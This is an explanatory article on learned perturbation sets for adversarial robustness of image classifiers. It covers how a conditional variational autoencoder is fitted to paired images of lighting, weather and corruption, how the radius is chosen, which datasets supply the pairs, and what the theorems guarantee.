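# Perturbation sets learned from paired images: threat models for real lighting, weather and image corruption

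## What is a learned perturbation set?

A learned perturbation set is a collection of altered versions of an image, produced by a generative model trained on recorded examples of the alteration. It defines, in a form that a computer can search, which changes to a picture should not change an image classifier's answer, such as dimmer light, fog, or a lens slightly out of focus. The idea belongs to adversarial robustness, the part of machine learning that deals with inputs chosen to make a model fail. Wong and Kolter (2020) gave this definition in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2021.

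### Classifiers, loss and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a function h that takes the numbers making up an image and returns a label, usually the one it scores highest. CIFAR-10 is a widely used research dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frog, cat and truck. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a CIFAR-10 classifier receives 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1.

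The loss, written ℓ(h(x), y), measures how wrong the classifier h is on an image x with correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. If the classifier assigns "frog" a probability of 0.9 for a picture of a frog, the loss is 0.11; at a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30. Training changes the classifier's parameters a little at a time to reduce the loss.

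An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image so that the loss rises. Lecture notes from MIT define adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has crafted to make a model misbehave in some chosen way, such as a natural photograph altered imperceptibly until the classifier mislabels it. For an image x with label y, the attacker wants the

maximum of ℓ(h(x′), y) over all x′ in S(x).

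Here S(x) is the perturbation set, which contains all the images that count as acceptable changed versions of x. The problem needs this limit because an attacker free to pick any image could replace the frog with a truck, and a classifier that then answered "truck" would be correct. Choosing S(x) means choosing a threat model, which specifies the changes a classifier must withstand. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, that researchers typically choose the set so that every member keeps the true label of x.

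S(x) nearly always holds too many images to try one by one, so attackers search it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and takes a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the step leaves S(x), the attacker moves back to the nearest point inside, then repeats the process, often tens of times. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a worst-case search. Because a search can miss images that fool the classifier, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. Croce and colleagues warn that a badly tuned search makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

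### Why a ball of pixel noise leaves out ordinary change

Most research on adversarial robustness has used one threat model, the ℓp ball:

S(x) = {x + δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε}.

The perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 changes, one for each colour value, and the norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures its overall size. For p = 2, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and for p = ∞ it is the largest single change. The radius ε is the maximum size allowed. For CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues set ε to 0.5 for the ℓ2 ball and 8/255 (about 0.03) for the ℓ∞ ball, both values established in earlier work.

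Suppose somebody turns up a lamp and every colour value in the frog photograph rises by 0.2, ignoring the cap at 1. A person sees the same frog, better lit, but the ℓ2 distance between the two photographs is √(3,072 × 0.2²), or about 11.1, which is 22 times the usual radius of 0.5. A ball of that radius allows a uniform brightening of only 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009 per colour value. That is a little over two steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file, and hardly anyone would notice it. The brighter photograph is also outside the usual ℓ∞ ball, since 0.2 is more than six times that ball's radius.

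Widening the ball to a radius of 11.1 includes the brighter photograph, but also many images that do not belong. Turning a 6 × 6 block of pixels from black to white moves an image a distance of √108, about 10.4, so the attacker could paint over the frog's head. Any photograph whose colour values have a standard deviation of 0.2 or less also lies within 11.1 of a plain grey rectangle, which shows no object at all. A blog post by Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, makes the general point that a small ball often leaves out the changes that matter, and a ball large enough to include them is unreasonably large.

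Formulas exist for some changes beyond pixel noise. Researchers have built perturbation sets for rotations, defined by an angle, and for shifts, defined by a number of pixels. Lighting is harder to describe this way. When a lamp moves across a kitchen, the new shadows and highlights depend on the shapes and materials of everything on the counter, which a single photograph records only in part. According to Locus Lab, people who built realistic attacks of this kind before 2020 mostly did so without a defined set. They left the attacker unconstrained or relied on human judges to pick out the reasonable examples. This was a problem for defenders, because the methods for training and certifying robust classifiers all need an S(x) that a computer can search or bound.

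### The definition

Wong and Kolter asked how one might train a model to withstand changes that nobody has defined in advance. Their answer keeps the ball but puts it in a different space. A generator g is a neural network with two inputs, the clean image x and a list of numbers z called the latent vector, and its output is a perturbed image. The entries of z work like dials that control what happens to the image, although in a trained network no single dial need correspond to anything with a name. The learned perturbation set is everything the generator can produce from x while the dials stay within a fixed distance of zero:

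S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

A generator simple enough to work by hand has one dial, u, and changes brightness only:

g(u, x) = (1 + 0.1u)x, with |u| ≤ 3.

At u = 0 the image is unchanged. At u = −3 every colour value falls to 70% of its original, and at u = 3 it rises to 130%, so a value of 0.5 can end up anywhere between 0.35 and 0.65. For an image whose values are all 0.5, the ends of the set are at ℓ2 distance 8.3 from x, well outside any ball in common use. But the set is a line segment in a space of 3,072 dimensions. It contains only darker and brighter copies of x, so no head is painted out and no image is reduced to a grey rectangle. The radius of 3 doesn't correspond to a fixed change in pixel values, because the generator determines how far a unit of u moves the image.

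Real generators have more adjustable numbers, though far fewer than the image has colour values. Wong and Kolter's lighting model uses a latent vector of 256 numbers for images of 125 × 187 pixels, which have about 70,000 colour values. The model is a conditional variational autoencoder, a type of generative model that also learns how to scale and shift the latent vector for each image. The bound ε applies to the vector before that scaling and shifting, called the normalised latent vector and also written u here.

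A probabilistic version produces typical changes instead of the worst one. It replaces the search over the ball with a random draw from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with everything beyond radius ε cut off. In the brightness example, about 68% of draws have u between −1 and 1, which changes the brightness by at most a tenth, and only about 4% change it by more than a fifth. Wong and Kolter then use the generator's output as the centre of a second normal distribution, over images. A generator controlled by a few hundred numbers can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images, so a real photograph will almost never match one exactly. The second distribution gives every photograph a likelihood under the model, so one can check whether it is high. Draws from this version can also be added to a training set, which is known as data augmentation.

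### Searching and training over the set

Once S(x) has this form, the attacker can run PGD by taking the gradient with respect to the latent vector instead of the image. After each step, if the vector is longer than ε, the attacker shrinks it back to length ε.

For example, a crude classifier might label a photograph "day" if its average colour value exceeds 0.38 and "night" otherwise. It correctly labels a daytime photograph with an average of 0.5. The loss rises as the picture darkens, so PGD with a step of 1 moves u from 0 to −1, −2 and −3, and the average falls to 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35. The next step would reach −4, but the projection returns u to −3. At 0.35 the classifier outputs "night", so the search has found an adversarial example. The same classifier passes the standard ℓ2 test on this photograph, because a change of ℓ2 norm 0.5 can move the average by at most 0.009. Robustness over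 a learned set also does not imply robustness to pixel noise, which this generator never produces.

Adversarial training turns the search into a defence. Its objective fits on one line:

minimise over h the average, over training examples (x, y), of max { ℓ(h(x′), y) : x′ ∈ S(x) }.

Training against a perturbation set alternates between finding the changed version of each training image on which the classifier does worst and adjusting the classifier to do better on those versions. If the day-and-night example also includes a night photograph with an average of 0.25, then with a radius of 3, brightening can raise that average to 0.325 and darkening can lower the day photograph's to 0.35. A threshold of 0.34 therefore labels every member of both sets correctly. With a radius of 4, the night photograph could reach 0.35 and the day photograph could drop to 0.30, so the two sets would overlap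 and no threshold would work. Making a perturbation set too large can therefore make it impossible for any classifier to label every member correctly.

The justification for updating the classifier on the worst images found predates learned sets. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) bases it on Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. For continuously differentiable functions, the theorem implies that the gradient of the loss at the inner maximum is a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly cover the practice, because common networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD need not reach the true maximum. Madry and colleagues still found that the worst-case loss fell consistently during training. Their experiments used pixel perturbations, and Wong and Kolter adopted the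 procedure nearly unchanged, running the inner search in latent space.

### What the approach demands

The method replaces the formula with paired images (x, x̃), where x̃ is a changed version of x. Both images must show the same thing, because if the camera moves between exposures, the generator will learn the movement along with the change in light. This makes some pairs hard to get, since nobody can photograph a street with and without fog at the same instant. Other researchers working at about the same time built generators that don't need pairs, for instance by translating between whole collections of images, but Wong and Kolter argue that pairs allow more targeted and complex sets. They make no assumption about the type of change, and their two main experiments use data from very different sources.

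Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced CIFAR-10-C in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They wrote programs that apply 15 types of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, to existing images at five levels of severity. They meant the collection for testing and discouraged training on it. Wong and Kolter acknowledge departing from this when they fit their generator to 12 of the types at the highest severity. They leave out the three kinds of noise because these resemble what an ℓp ball already covers.

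Murmann, Gharbi and colleagues (2019) introduced the Multi-Illumination dataset in *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild*. They photographed 1,016 indoor scenes in 95 rooms, each scene under 25 lighting conditions, by swivelling a motorised flash so that in most shots its light bounced off a wall or the ceiling. No photograph in a scene counts as the original, so Wong and Kolter trained on random pairs of lighting conditions. Their classifier assigns a material such as wood or fabric to each pixel instead of one label to the whole picture.

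The pairs also determine what "weather" and "lighting" mean in any result. In CIFAR-10-C, a program draws the fog over each image using a standard algorithm for random textures. For the lighting photographs, Murmann and colleagues switched off the room lights and closed the blinds, so the flash supplied more than 99% of the light. A classifier that withstands every member of a set fitted to those photographs has passed a test on flash-lit homes and offices. Testing whether it can cope with low sun or street lamps would require photographs taken in those conditions.

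## How is the set fitted to pairs of images?

Fitting uses pairs of a clean image x and its changed version x̃ to produce a generator g and a radius ε. Wong and Kolter train the generator as part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). CVAEs usually generate an image from a label such as "frog", but this one generates x̃ from x. They then set the radius from pairs not used in training.

### Three networks and one training step

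A CVAE consists of three networks. The posterior encoder takes both images of a pair and returns a mean μ(x, x̃) and a standard deviation σ(x, x̃) for each entry of the latent vector. These define a normal distribution centred on the latent vector that should turn x into x̃. The prior network takes only the clean image x and returns μ(x) and σ(x), which define a normal distribution over the latent vectors that are plausible for x when the change is not specified. The decoder is the generator g.

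In one training step, the encoder might receive a photograph x of a frog and its foggy copy x̃, and it returns means μ(x, x̃) and standard deviations σ(x, x̃). The training program draws a random vector u from a standard normal distribution and computes z = μ(x, x̃) + σ(x, x̃)u. The decoder turns x and z into an image. The program compares this image with the real foggy copy, then adjusts the parameters of all three networks to reduce the loss. Drawing u first and scaling it afterwards (the "reparameterization trick") makes z a smooth function of the encoder's outputs, so the gradient can pass back through z to the encoder.

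The finished perturbation set uses only the prior network and the decoder, because the encoder needs a changed image as input. Someone searching for the worst changed image doesn't have that image yet.

Wong and Kolter report that their variational autoencoders avoid the blurry images such models are known for, because the decoder receives the clean image and has to model only how it changes.

### The training objective

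Ideally, training would maximise the probability that the model gives to x̃ when the input is x. Computing that probability means averaging over every possible latent vector, which is infeasible, so CVAE training maximises a lower bound:

log p(x̃ | x) ≥ E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] − KL(posterior ‖ prior).

The E stands for an average over latent vectors z drawn from the encoder's bell curve. The decoder's output serves as the centre of a normal distribution with variance 1 in each colour value, so log p(x̃ | z, x) equals −½‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² plus a constant. Maximising the bound therefore means minimising

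½‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² + β × KL(posterior ‖ prior),

with β equal to 1. In practice researchers change β to shift the balance between the two terms.

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, draw a value from the first distribution, take the logarithm of how many times more probable that value is under the first than under the second, and average over many draws. The result is zero if the distributions coincide and grows as they separate. For a single dial, let d be the distance between the posterior and prior means, counted in prior standard deviations, and let s be the posterior standard deviation divided by the prior one. Then

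KL = ½(s² + d² − 1 − ln s²).

In one latent dimension, a posterior as wide as the prior but centred two standard deviations away has a KL divergence of 2 from the prior. If the posterior instead has the same centre as the prior and half its width, the divergence is 0.32. The total is the sum over all latent dimensions.

Without this penalty, training would push each pair into its own tiny region of latent space, far from the others, because that makes x̃ easiest to reproduce. A ball large enough to hold all the regions would be mostly gaps, and the decoder's output in a gap could be anything. The penalty discourages distant, narrow regions, so the regions stay close together and overlap. If β is too large, the encoder returns the prior for every pair, z carries no information about the change, and the decoder can do no better than output an average of all the changed versions.

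The right β depends on the data. Wong and Kolter raised it from 0 to 0.01 over the first 400 of 1,000 passes through the CIFAR-10-C pairs, and from 0 to 1 over the same period for the lighting pairs.

### Why the ball is in u

The prior network gives each image its own centre and scale, so a fixed ball in z would cover a different part of the prior for each image. For example, if z has two coordinates and σ(x) = (0.5, 2), moving z by 1 is a shift of two standard deviations along the first coordinate and half of one along the second. The rescaled variable u = (z − μ(x))/σ(x) has the same standard normal prior for every image, so the same ball ‖u‖ ≤ ε can be used for all of them. In the example, this ball corresponds to an ellipse in z centred on μ(x), which for ε = 3 extends 1.5 from the centre along the first coordinate and 6 along the second.

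Locus Lab builds the scaling into the generator, which computes μ(x) and σ(x) from the clean image, converts u to z, and then decodes z.

### Choosing the radius

The rule for the radius compares the encoder's answer with the prior network's answer on pairs from a validation set, which the training did not use:

ε = the maximum over validation pairs of ‖(μ(x, x̃) − μ(x))/σ(x)‖₂.

Three made-up pairs with two dials show how it works.

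| Change | μ(x) | σ(x) | μ(x, x̃) | Normalised difference | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (2.5, 4) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| Brightness | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| Snow | (−1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 5) | (6, 8) | 10 |

The rule gives ε = 10. The three shifts have similar lengths in z (4.3, 4 and 5). The snow pair has the longest shift after normalisation, mainly because its prior is narrow.

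The rule relies on the decoder having learned to reproduce x̃ from latent vectors near μ(x, x̃). If the ball contains all of these means, then for each validation pair the set includes an image about as close to the real x̃ as the encoder and decoder can get. Locus Lab's post demonstrates this with a single CIFAR-10 frog and its 12 corrupted copies. The largest length is 10.58, which is rounded up to a radius of 11. For real use, the post recommends held-out pairs, so that the radius also suits images outside the training data.

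A small radius leaves out real changes, and a large one includes images that no camera has recorded. Wong and Kolter would rather make the radius too large, because if it is too small, a classifier can pass the test and then fail on the changes the test was meant to cover. If the set contains all the real changes, the worst loss over the set is at least as high as the worst loss over the real changes, so a good score can be trusted. A bad score is harder to interpret because the set may include images in which the objects can't be seen. At the full radius of the lighting model, for example, the worst-case images begin to show dark shadows that hide the objects.

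Because ε is the maximum length over the encoded pairs, a single pair sets it. Without the snow pair in the table, ε would fall from 10 to 5. The CIFAR-10-C model has about 12,000 validation pairs, from 1,000 images with 12 corruptions each. Half of the encoded pairs have a length of at most 3.9 and three-quarters have at most 10.2, but the longest gives a radius of 28. Much of the long tail consists of whole types of corruption. A ball of radius 5 covers defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression, but leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic distortion and glass blur. The lighting model has a shorter tail, with a median length of 7.35 and a maximum of 17.

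A faulty pair, such as two photographs of different things, would enlarge the radius just as heavy snow does. Using the 99th percentile instead of the maximum would protect against that, but might miss one real change in a hundred. Wong and Kolter use percentiles to report results at several radii, but they ran adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at the full radius of 28.

A radius of 28 standard deviations is only somewhat larger than the typical length of a random draw from a standard normal distribution with about 500 latent coordinates, which is about √500, or 22. Spread evenly, 28 amounts to 1.25 standard deviations per coordinate. But the ball also contains vectors that put all 28 on a single coordinate, and some of these lie in directions that no training pair used.

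### What Wong and Kolter built in 2020

The CIFAR-10-C model had 600,000 training pairs, from 12 corruptions of each of 50,000 images. The encoder stacks the clean and corrupted images into a six-channel input and passes it through four residual blocks, which are groups of layers that add their output to their input. These blocks keep the full 32 × 32 grid, which image networks often shrink, and save computation by squeezing 64 channels to 16 and expanding them again. Wong and Kolter chose this design because the corruptions alter an image locally, so shrinking the grid brings little benefit. The prior network has the same layout but takes only the clean image. The decoder converts the latent vector into one extra 32 × 32 channel, attaches it to the clean image, and passes the result through four more blocks.

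The encoder and the prior network output the logarithm of the variance, and exponentiating it can produce numbers too large for the computer, which makes training fail abruptly. To prevent this, Wong and Kolter pass the output through a function that keeps the variance between 0.001 and 10. The learned variances settled inside that range, so the limit seems to have done no harm. The lower bound also stops the radius from becoming extremely large, because the radius rule divides by σ(x), and a variance of at least 0.001 keeps σ(x) above 0.03.

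Fitting this model took 22 hours on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. Adversarially training the classifier on the finished set took another 28 hours.

Lighting changes larger areas of an image, so Wong and Kolter adapted a U-Net to model it. A U-Net shrinks an image in stages and enlarges it again, with skip connections that carry detail from each shrinking stage to the enlarging stage of the same size. They spread the 256 latent variables over the skip connections, with 128 at the finest resolution and 64, 32, 16 and 16 at successively coarser ones. The model can therefore describe lighting changes at five scales, from the edge of a shadow to the general brightness of a room. Training took 16 hours on one Quadro RTX 8000 GPU.

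They then fine-tuned the model on larger images, for 100 passes at 250 × 375 pixels and 25 at 500 × 750. At the largest size they had to raise β to 10 to keep the samples looking reasonable. As the images got larger, the radius went from 17 to 25 and then down to 21, although the scenes and lamps were the same. A radius therefore has meaning only for the model that produced it, so classifiers can be compared at ε = 17 only if they were evaluated with the same generator.

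### Which image the generator starts from

With CIFAR-10-C, the experimenter can choose which images to pair, and Wong and Kolter compared three strategies. The first always starts from the clean image and generates a corrupted one. The second draws both members of the pair at random from the clean image and its corrupted copies. The third draws both at random from the corrupted copies only.

| Pairs | Radius ε | KL divergence | Reconstruction error (mean squared, × 10⁻⁴) |
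|---|---|---|---|
| Clean to corrupted | 28 | 69 | 5.7 |
| Any to any, clean included | 34 | 161 | 8.3 |
| Corrupted to corrupted | 28 | 183 | 8.5 |

Starting from the clean image gave the best fit, and Wong and Kolter recommend it wherever a clean image exists. The KL column may explain why. It measures, in nats, how much information the latent vector must supply about x̃ beyond what x already provides. A value of 69 nats is about 100 bits. Naming one of 12 corruptions takes fewer than 4 bits, so most of the rest presumably describes random detail such as the position of each snowflake. If the generator must turn a blurred frog into a snowy one, the latent vector must also supply the detail that the blur removed.

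The first and third rows have equal radii, but the median encoded pair has a length of 3.9 with clean starting images and 10.8 with corrupted ones, so the first model places most corruptions much closer to the centre. The second strategy has the largest radius, probably because its generator must also be able to return the clean image. In the first strategy, the clean image is never a target, so training doesn't guarantee that S(x) contains x. Defenders who want the set to include the unchanged image need to add it.

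The lighting photographs include no original, so their random pairs resemble the third strategy.

To test how many changed versions of each image the fit needs, Wong and Kolter used MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, for which they could write down the true set. They rotated each digit by up to 45 degrees, scaled it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, and placed it at random on a larger canvas. One model received fresh random changes throughout training, a second received a single fixed changed copy of each digit, and a third received five. All three ended with a radius of 14 and came equally close to the test images, with an approximation error of 0.10 or 0.11. The model with one copy was slightly worse on average over random draws (0.61 against 0.54), and using five copies removed the difference.

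One copy per digit can be enough because the generator learns from 59,000 digits, each with a different rotation and size. The result may not carry over to snow or shadows, since this decoder had built-in modules that rotate, scale and shift an image, and training only had to find the right settings for them. In a second MNIST experiment, on ℓ∞ pixel noise, Wong and Kolter reduced β to 0.01 to get reasonable samples, and the KL values were about 600, compared with 22 for the rotations. Independent noise in every pixel has no pattern that a short latent vector could summarise.

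### Where the pairs come from

The easiest way to get pairs is to run a program that alters clean images. The two images in each pair line up exactly, and only computing time limits how many pairs can be made. Beyond CIFAR-10-C, most collections come from researchers who train networks to remove weather from photographs. They use the pairs in the opposite direction, with x̃ as the input and x as the target. *CFANet* (2026), for example, trains on tens of thousands of pairs with computer-generated snow and haze.

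Programs differ in how much of the scene they take into account. According to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026), corruption benchmarks use a simplified approximation of fog with fixed parameter schedules, while simulators for driving research compute fog from depth, scene geometry and illumination. *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025) introduces DriveWeather, a driving dataset in which a depth map controls how thick the fog appears at each point. The pairs were still checked by hand, and those misaligned by movement in the scene were removed. *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) covers building sites in graded fog, rain and snow, and at night.

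A second source of pairs is a real scene photographed under controlled conditions. The Multi-Illumination dataset varies the light, and *WeatherBench* (Guan, Song and colleagues, 2025) varies the weather. Guan, Song and colleagues took machines that produce rain, snow and haze to outdoor locations and photographed each scene from a tripod before and after every stage. They worked under overcast skies with wind below 0.7 metres per second, and left the haze until last because it is slow to clear. They kept 42,002 of 50,000 pairs. The photographs are real, but the snow comes from "snow oil" in a generator and the haze from a heated mixture of oil and water. To get exact pairs, they cropped the images around static objects such as buildings and parked cars, and left out trees. A perturbation set fitted to these pairs would therefore be based on little evidence of what rain does to foliage.

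A scene can't be photographed with and without natural bad weather at the same instant, so researchers take the two images moments apart. The *GT-Rain Single Image Deraining Challenge Report* (2024) describes a rain dataset made this way, with frames picked by hand from YouTube live streams. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained on WeatherStream in *Pseudo-Label Guided Real-World Image De-weathering*. That dataset also covers snow and fog, and its frames were selected automatically. The older Raindrop dataset, one of the training sets in *Uncertainty-Guided Adverse Weather Restoration via Gated Transformer Network* (2026), contains photographs with and without drops on the lens or the glass in front of it.

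| Dataset | Change | Origin of the pairs | Size | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 12 types | Blur, weather, digital | Program | 600,000 training pairs | Wong and Kolter |
| OTS | Haze | Program | 72,135 pairs | *CFANet* |
| Snow100K | Snow | Program | 50,000 training pairs | *CFANet* |
| DriveWeather | Seven driving conditions | Rendering | 29,750 pairs | *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* |
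| Multi-Illumination | Direction of light | Motorised flash | 1,016 scenes, 25 photographs each | Murmann and colleagues |
| WeatherBench | Rain, snow, haze | Weather machines | 42,002 pairs | Guan and colleagues |
| GT-RAIN | Rain | Live streams | About 31,500 pairs | *GT-Rain Single Image Deraining Challenge Report* |
| WeatherStream | Rain, snow, fog | Live streams | 424 scenes, about 300 weathered frames each | Xu and colleagues |
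| Raindrop | Drops on glass | Photographs | 1,319 pairs | *Uncertainty-Guided Adverse Weather Restoration via Gated Transformer Network* |

The number of pairs in WeatherStream can be misleading, because its roughly 127,000 weathered frames come from only 424 clean images, one per scene. The MNIST test instead had many images with one changed copy of each, so its encouraging result is little evidence about a generator fitted to 424 scenes.

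The newest approach generates the clean image in each pair. *MeteoVerse* (2026) starts from more than 50,000 real video clips of rain, snow and fog and uses existing generative models to produce a sunny version of each. If a perturbation set were fitted to these pairs, x̃ would be real and x artificial, so the generator would take only artificial clear images as input during training, but real ones in use.

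### What misaligned pairs do to the fit

Photographs taken minutes apart differ in more than the weather. In *Learning Real-World Image De-Weathering with Imperfect Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that cars had moved, leaves had swayed, colour and light had shifted, and snow had melted between the two shots, even in datasets with strict selection rules. Photographs of raindrops on glass have the same problem. *WeatherRemover* (2026) distinguishes a carefully aligned subset of the Raindrop test images, with only 58 of the 249 pairs.

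The reconstruction term is very sensitive to such shifts. If a 32 × 32 RGB image is black on the left and white on the right, a one-pixel sideways shift of the camera can turn a column of 32 pixels from black to white, which adds 96 to the squared error. Brightening the whole image by 0.1 adds only 31. Training therefore pushes the model harder to reproduce the shift than to reproduce a visible change of light.

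If the latent vector can encode a mismatch between the paired images, the mismatch becomes part of the set, and the pair with the worst mismatch may determine the set's radius. In an extreme case, a car drives off between the two shots, and the set for the photograph of the car may include the empty road, for which the label "car" is wrong. If the latent vector cannot encode the mismatch, the decoder lowers its expected error by averaging over the possibilities, which produces blurry images.

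Wong and Kolter did not face this problem, since their corrupted images came from programs and their lighting photographs from a fixed viewpoint. The available measurements come from work on removing weather from images. In 2023 Liu and colleagues trained a network on 129 scenes of real rain and snow and tested it on 45 others. They scored it by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which rises as the squared error falls. Training on the raw pairs gave 22.01 dB. Correcting colour, correcting position and using a loss that tolerates small shifts each gave between 22.14 and 22.18 dB, and combinations reached 22.24 dB.

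Their own method first trains a helper network to produce a new clean target from several neighbouring weathered frames. The new target keeps the layout and colours of the weathered frame, because removing rain is easier to learn than reproducing the random mismatches in the original target. Training on both targets gave 22.40 dB, about 9% less squared error than training on the raw pairs. In 2025 Xu and colleagues raised this to 22.51 dB with a better way of combining frames. Some of that gain may come from the extra frames rather than better alignment.

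The test understates the effect, which looks modest. The clean photographs in the 45 test scenes were also taken at a different moment, so even a network that removed the rain perfectly would score lower wherever the scene had changed. An attacker also looks for the worst member of a perturbation set, and a few pairs with missing cars may be enough to supply it even when the average error is small.

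## What do the theorems guarantee about the set?

A formula, such as that of an ℓp ball, defines exactly which perturbations are in a set. A set learned from image pairs might omit the changes it was meant to describe, or generate them only rarely. Wong and Kolter define a property to guard against each failure and prove that a CVAE comes to satisfy both as its training objective improves.

### The two properties

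The necessary subset property concerns worst-case search. For a pair (x, x̃), the set S(x) has this property at approximation error δ if it contains an image within δ of x̃. In the theorems, the distance is the squared error summed over all m colour values.

The one-parameter brightness generator g(u, x) = (1 + 0.1u)x with |u| ≤ 3 can turn an image whose 3,072 values all equal 0.5 into one with any uniform value from 0.35 to 0.65. If x̃ is a copy with every value at 0.6, then u = 2 reproduces it exactly and the approximation error is zero. If every value is 0.7, the nearest member of the set is the image at 0.65, and the error is 3,072 × 0.05², or about 7.7. A copy with only its left half brightened to 0.6 has the same error, because the nearest member is 0.55 everywhere. A larger radius would let the generator reproduce the copy at 0.7, but the half-brightened copy needs a different generator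 because this one scales every value by the same factor.

The property only penalises a set for leaving images out, so a set containing every possible image has zero approximation error for every pair, even though no classifier could be robust over it.

The sufficient likelihood property concerns the probabilistic version of the set, in which random draws of u give a distribution over images. S(x) has the property at a given level if the probability density of x̃, averaged over the draws of u, is at least that level. Because an image has 3,072 values, this density is tiny even if the decoder reproduces x̃ exactly on every draw: (2π) to the power −1,536, or about 10 to the power −1,226. Wong and Kolter therefore prove a bound on the average squared error instead. A low average error guarantees a likelihood close to this maximum, because the average of exp(−error/2) is never below exp(−average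 error/2).

### Theorem 1

Both theorems rest on one assumption about a single pair. Assumption 1 is that training has reached thresholds R and K₁, …, K_k such that

E[log p(x̃ | z, x)] ≥ R and KL(posterior ‖ prior) ≤ ½(K₁ + … + K_k).

E is the average over latent vectors drawn from the posterior, k is the number of latent dimensions, and the KL divergence in dimension i is at most K_i/2. The factor ½ affects the constants, although the restatement in the paper's appendix omits it.

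Let r be the radius of the ball that holds a share 1 − α of a k-dimensional standard normal distribution. By Theorem 1, there is a latent vector z with

‖(z − μ(x))/σ(x)‖ ≤ ε and ‖g(z, x) − x̃‖² ≤ δ,

where

ε = Br + √(K₁ + … + K_k) and δ = −(2R + m ln 2π)/(1 − α).

The constant B depends on the K_i and equals 1 when they are all zero. If the CVAE reconstructs x̃ well and its posterior stays near its prior, then the learned set with radius ε has the necessary subset property for that pair. As R rises to its maximum of −½m ln 2π and the K_i fall to zero, ε approaches r and δ approaches zero.

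The proof first converts the threshold R into a bound on squared error. Since log p(x̃ | z, x) = −½‖x̃ − g(z, x)‖² − ½m ln 2π, the squared error, averaged over draws from the posterior, is at most T = −2R − m ln 2π.

A low average error implies that some point near the centre has low error. Each draw is z = μ(x, x̃) + σ(x, x̃)v, where v is a standard normal vector. Suppose that every v of length r or less gave an error above T/(1 − α). These draws have total probability 1 − α, so they alone would contribute more than T to the average. The other draws cannot reduce it because a squared error is never negative, so the average would exceed T, which contradicts the threshold. At least one v of length r or less therefore gives an error of at most T/(1 − α), which is δ.

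This point is near the centre of the posterior, whereas the perturbation set is a ball around the centre of the prior. In the prior's coordinates the point is

u = (z − μ(x))/σ(x) = sv + d,

where s and d are the ratio of standard deviations and the distance between means from the KL formula, taken dimension by dimension. By the triangle inequality, ‖u‖ is at most the largest s times r, plus ‖d‖.

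The KL threshold limits both s and d. In each dimension,

s² + d² − 1 − ln s² ≤ K_i.

For any t > 0, t − ln t is at least 1. Taking t = s² gives d² ≤ K_i, and summing over the dimensions gives ‖d‖ ≤ √(K₁ + … + K_k). Dropping d² instead gives s² − ln s² ≤ 1 + K_i, which sets an upper bound on s². This bound is 1 when K_i = 0 and 1.93 when K_i = 0.27. Wong and Kolter write it with the Lambert W function, the inverse of t·eᵗ. B is the square root of the largest of these bounds, which completes the proof.

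The argument works for any decoder, smooth or not, and for any β used in training, because it takes R and the K_i as given.

### The bound for the CIFAR-10-C model

Wong and Kolter's average measurements on test pairs are enough to estimate the bound for their corruption model, although the arithmetic below is not theirs. The model has about 512 latent dimensions. Its reconstruction error is 5.73 × 10⁻⁴ per colour value, or 1.76 over all 3,072 values. Its KL divergence is 69.3, so the K_i add up to 138.6.

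With α = 0.5, r is the median length of a 512-dimensional standard normal draw, which is 22.6. If the KL is spread evenly over the dimensions, each K_i is 0.27 and B is 1.39. The bound is then ε = 1.39 × 22.6 + 11.8, or about 43, and δ = 1.76/0.5, or about 3.5.

| Case | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| KL spread evenly, α = 0.5 | 43 | 3.5 |
| KL spread evenly, α = 0.01 | 45 | 1.8 |
| KL confined to 50 dimensions, α = 0.5 | 65 | 3.5 |
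| Posterior never wider than the prior, α = 0.5 | 34 | 3.5 |

Nearly all draws in 512 dimensions have about the same length, so the ball for α = 0.01, which holds 99% of them, is hardly larger than one that holds half. The last row may be the most realistic. The posterior encoder takes x̃ as well as x as input, so it is probably more certain than the prior network, but we can't confirm this from the KL value alone.

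All four theoretical radii are larger than the radius of 28 that Wong and Kolter used, so Theorem 1 does not establish that the set they used contains a close copy of each real corrupted image. The gap is widest for the hardest pairs. If a pair's posterior mean lies 28 from the prior's centre (‖d‖ = 28), its KL divergence is at least 392 and the theorem requires a radius above 50.

A measurement also supports this. When Wong and Kolter searched the ball of radius 28 for the member closest to each test image, the average error was 0.005 to 0.006 per colour value, whereas a δ of 3.5 is only 0.0011 per value. Either the close copies lie outside radius 28 or the search failed to find them. A possible reason is that the radius rule relies on the decoder's output at the posterior mean, but training almost never samples near that point. In 512 dimensions, fewer than one posterior draw in 10,000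 comes within 20 standard deviations of the mean.

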